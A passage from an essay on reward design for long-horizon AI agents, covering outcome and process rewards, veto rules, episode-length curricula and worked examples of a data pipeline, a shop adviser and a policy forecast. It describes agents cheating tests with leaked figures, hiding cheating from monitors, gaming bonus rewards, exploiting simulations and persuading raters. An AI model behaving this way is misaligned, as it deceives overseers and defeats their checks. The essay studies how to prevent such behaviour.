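Many tasks fall between these rows, and designers often add the two kinds of reward together. This helps an agent learn but gives little protection against cheating. Suppose honest attempts at the rebuild pass 30% of the time and every step scores 0.8. An attempt that copies the leaked figures at step 15 always passes, and the engineer scores only that step 0. Its average step score is 0.78, just 0.02 lower than an honest attempt's, while its average outcome reward is 0.7 higher. Honest attempts would earn a higher total reward on average only if the average step score counted more than 35 times as much as the outcome.

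A veto, which gives an attempt no reward if the engineer rejects any step as dishonest, works better. Cheating then earns less reward than honest work as long as the engineer catches more than 70% of cheats. Once honest attempts pass 80% of the time, that threshold falls to 20%. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, uses a similar rule for web-development tasks, giving zero reward if the project fails to build or the agent fakes the result. A veto can still teach an agent to hide its cheating, as can any penalty for what a monitor notices.

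Other added rewards are useful only at the start. Moonshot's model *Kimi K2.5* (2026) can split a task among several sub-agents that work at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward for the part of the system that directs them:

$$R = O + aP + bF$$

Here $O$ is the outcome of the task, $P$ rewards a real gain in speed over doing the work in sequence, and $F$ rewards getting every sub-agent to finish. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights $a$ and $b$ to zero. Early on, the extra rewards encourage the system to try working in parallel. If these rewards stayed, the system could earn them by starting sub-agents that the task didn't need.

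The same risk applies to E-GRPO, a method that *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes. It gives research agents a partial bonus for retrieving key names and other entities, which might teach an agent to mention as many entities as possible. A company should fade out rewards that only help the agent get started, but keep a veto throughout training.

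### Letting outcomes choose among approved actions

Outcomes can also have a smaller role, as in the intermediate version of Ought's business adviser, which uses predicted long-term results only to choose between actions that people consider about equally good. Suppose an expert scores five plans for soundness at 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.50 and 0.30. The adviser may then use predicted profit to choose among the top three. It would consider the profit from a plan that relied on deceiving a supplier only if the expert had rated that plan highly.

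The search engine in Ought's example limits the influence of outcomes in another way. People define what makes a search result trustworthy or relevant, and users' ratings only adjust how much each criterion counts, so they can't introduce a new one.

The protection weakens if the company trains the adviser to imitate the winning plans. Predicted profit then influences training, which over many rounds favours plans that raise the prediction and still satisfy the expert, including plans that fool the expert. The company can limit this by treating scores as equal only when they are very close and by having a second expert review some of the winning plans without seeing their predicted profits.

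### Lengthening episodes gradually

When an agent almost never finishes a long task, developers can keep the outcome reward and shorten the task. Motwani and colleagues did this with chained maths problems, where the answer to one problem is used in the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet costs ten times that, and the number of dollars Betty still needs to buy the wallet becomes the number of pages in each of James's letters. Only the final answer, 1,040 pages a year, earns a reward.

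The improvement on longer chains depended on the order of training. After practising chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7% before training, so it succeeded often enough to learn from the next stage. Training on a random mixture of lengths with the same computing power did not improve results on the longer chains.

Developers of agents more often keep the task the same and raise the number of turns allowed per attempt during training. In preliminary experiments for *AgentGym-RL* (2025), starting with a high limit often led to repetitive, unproductive actions and then to training collapse. *Long-MDR* (2026) starts its research agents with a small turn limit and raises it to 75. Full tasks in *KLong* can take more than 12 hours, so most early attempts run out of time. A model then scores the code produced so far against detailed criteria,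 so an unfinished attempt can still receive some reward.

*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that success levelled off as the turn limit was raised, while compute use kept rising. The paper's controller keeps the limit close to the number of turns within which 90% of successful attempts finish. It had the best success rates in the paper's comparison and saved up to a quarter of the tokens.

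Episodes can also start near the end of the task and get longer as training progresses. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records of successful attempts to start the agent near the finish, then moved the starting point back as the agent became reliable. The agent received a reward only for completing the task. The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

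| Training method | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison of whole attempts | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| An earlier method that also moves the start back | 83.0% | 61.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| Du and colleagues | 90.1% | 80.2% |

Part of the gain probably comes from how the method assigns credit. It compares actions that lead to a promising state separately from actions that finish the task from there. The smaller margins are uncertain because the other methods' figures come from earlier papers and the three evaluations all used a single trained model. The method also needs a successful example of every training task.

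None of these schedules corrects a bad reward. If the agent can cheat on the final test, a longer episode gives it more room to prepare. The company should also test the agent with the same turn limit it will have in use. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents had the largest advantage over untrained ones when they had many turns. With few turns the advantage shrank, and on some tasks the untrained agent did better. The paper conjectures that this training mainly strengthens abilities that need many turns to be useful, and doesn't necessarily improve each action.

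### The data pipeline

The company can measure the rebuild in an afternoon, and its engineer can judge most of the steps. The agent could cheat the test by finding the correct figures, so the company keeps them on a separate machine, which copies the finished pipeline and runs it. A hidden fault would do limited harm if the old pipeline runs alongside the new one for a month. These answers favour outcome reward, but the agent passes only 1.5% of the time.

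The company should therefore reward the hidden-data test and start training near the end of the task, moving the starting point earlier as the agent improves. Engineers prepare a correct state at step 30, and the agent does the last ten steps, succeeding 35% of the time. When that rate reaches 80%, the agent starts from step 20 instead. Even if it has learned nothing that helps with the ten new steps, it gets through them 35% of the time and finishes 80% of those attempts, so it succeeds 28% of the time overall. The same calculation applies when the start moves to step 10 and then to the beginning. The hidden-data test gives a useful signal throughout, and nobody has to write a test for each checkpoint.

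Training optimises over the whole episode. The engineer reviews the work ten steps at a time and can veto the reward if the system breaks any of a short list of rules, such as the rule against discarding records without permission. When the system attempts a deletion, the harness holds it for approval.

The company keeps two checks out of training. The first is a second hidden month of data, preferably an unusual one such as December, with its rush of sales and returns. For the second, an engineer closely reads some successful attempts. If many pipelines pass on the first month and fail on the second, and the engineer finds only honest mistakes, the reward should cover more months of data. If the engineer finds an attempt that spent several steps preparing to cheat, the company should change to foresight approval with a one-step horizon and accept a lower pass rate.

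### An adviser judged weeks later

Suppose a company sells small shops an AI adviser that asks about their trade and recommends what to order. The company can measure how well the stock sold, but only after six weeks, so it could complete at most eight rounds of training a year. The sales figures are also noisy. If good advice raises profit by 5% while luck makes profits vary by 20%, the company needs about 250 shops getting good advice and 250 getting ordinary advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

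The adviser can't alter the sales records, and its involvement ends when the shop places the order. But it can affect how pleased the owner feels that day, so the owner's immediate rating would be a bad reward. An expert could judge the advice in advance, but would often lack the local knowledge needed to predict whether it will work.

Hindsight feedback suits this task. A rater scores each whole consultation after seeing six simulated weeks of sales, and that score is the reward. Every six weeks, the company corrects the simulation with real figures. Scoring the whole consultation gives the adviser credit for asking a useful question before it recommends anything. The optimisation horizon ends with the consultation, so training never rewards the adviser for making a shop easier to please next time.

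The company sets aside a random tenth of its shops and does not use their sales to correct the simulation or choose between versions of the adviser. It also asks owners for a second rating after three months, which it keeps out of training. If simulated profits keep rising while profits in the reserved shops stay flat, the adviser is exploiting the simulation. The choice of feedback would also change if the company let the adviser manage orders throughout the six weeks, because the adviser could then shape the consequences that the rater sees. An expert with access to the shop's records would have to rate its actions in advance.

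### A ten-year policy forecast

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system to forecast how a change in vaccination policy would affect hospital admissions ten years from now. No result will arrive in time to train the system, so the choice of feedback depends on whether people can judge its work. Epidemiologists probably can, if the developer divides the work into steps much as Ought divides a literature review. The system defines the quantity to forecast, finds comparable past policies, estimates the effect of each and combines the estimates. A persuasive but wrong forecast could mislead the ministry for years, which justifies giving up some brilliant reasoning that the epidemiologists can't follow.

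The developer should use foresight approval with a one-step horizon. Each step is one estimate and its evidence, small enough for an epidemiologist to check in an hour. Two epidemiologists rate each step separately. Few forecasts matter this much, so the developer can spend a lot on each rating. Rival teams could also compete to find the weakest estimate, since Farquhar and colleagues would accept tournaments as a source of approval. The raters should judge how well the evidence supports each estimate and ignore whether the forecast would lead to a policy they like. Otherwise they would reward the system for its effect on events ten years away.

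As a check outside training, the system uses the same method to make forecasts that people can score within a year. One common score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). An 80% forecast of something that happens scores 0.04. If highly rated forecasts score no better than poorly rated ones, the epidemiologists are probably rewarding persuasive writing, and the developer should stop training on their ratings. If the system keeps beating the epidemiologists' own one-year forecasts but they rate its reasoning poorly, the developer has a reason to add a reward based on the outcomes of short-term forecasts. Good one-year scores would still be only weak evidence that the system's ten-year forecasts are accurate.

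### What developers disclose

Moonshot and DeepSeek both publish parts of their training methods, and both rely heavily on scoring what an attempt produces. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using fixed rules or test cases to score attempts at tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek writes rubrics (lists of criteria), and a model judges each attempt against them. The same model also writes the attempts, and DeepSeek trains it to do both by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that the scoring is highly robust and needs few human labels.

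A judge that shares a network with the agent may also share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues warn of a related problem across the field, where training and evaluation use step-level signals that make the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then score better on both without getting better at the task.

Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on agent tasks up to a million tokens long. In codepointer's account, the reward for writing graphics-processor programs depends on their correctness and their speed compared with experts' versions. Exceeding the token budget gives a reward of −1. The reward also penalises known tricks, such as reusing stored inputs or lowering the precision of the arithmetic. Penalising these tricks is sensible, but it doesn't cover tricks that Moonshot didn't anticipate.

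Both companies train several specialist models and then merge them through on-policy distillation. The final model attempts a task, and a specialist's probabilities serve as feedback on each token. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the final model gives it 0.3, training makes the final model more likely to produce that token. Each piece of feedback covers only one token, but the specialists learned from rewards of the kinds just described, so a specialist that had learned to cheat could pass the habit on to the final model.

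*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that Moonshot published the components of its reward for directing sub-agents, but too little about the data, the optimiser and the effect of each component for others to reproduce the method. Readers also can't infer from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's disclosures how Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI reward long agent tasks. OpenAI described a reward in its account of the GPT-4o update, but only for chat replies.

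### The pull towards outcome reward

Moonshot AI prefers to train an agent end to end. Its *Kimi Researcher* says that systems that give each agent a fixed role are tied to particular model versions, and people have to keep revising them by hand as models and environments change. Human demonstrations are hard to collect for long tasks and go out of date when the tools change. Rewarding results avoids much of this work.

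Stuhlmüller and Byun called outcome-based optimisation an attractor, meaning a design that developers drift towards and find hard to leave. They thought this was due partly to the gains from end-to-end tuning and partly to habit. In 2022, they wrote that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and a research taste that favoured outcome-based training even where it worked worse.

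They hoped that process-based systems could be an attractor too, but admitted that it would be a much narrower one. A system that defends its components' roles protects only itself, and it needs a fairly clear line between components with a definite role and those without one. One reader doubted that maintainers would build in such a defence. Another replied that a system tuned only for outcomes may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which should worry its maintainers even if they care nothing for anyone else.

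The risk raised in the reply is real, but maintainers can also deal with it by collecting results from the unfamiliar conditions and training on those. That will often be cheaper than paying people to judge every step, so the objection holds wherever results are plentiful. The objection is weaker for tasks like the ten-year forecast, where a developer who wants to sell a useful system has to judge the reasoning because there is nothing else to train on.

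The pressure to use outcome reward is most dangerous on tasks whose results are easy to measure and easy for the agent to influence. Outcome reward is easy to provide on these tasks and produces the best scores, so a company that compares agents by those scores will choose it. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would probably switch to supervising the process for the most important uses, and that laws or norms might help. But they thought the switch would be possible only if somebody had already learned how to build competitive systems that way.
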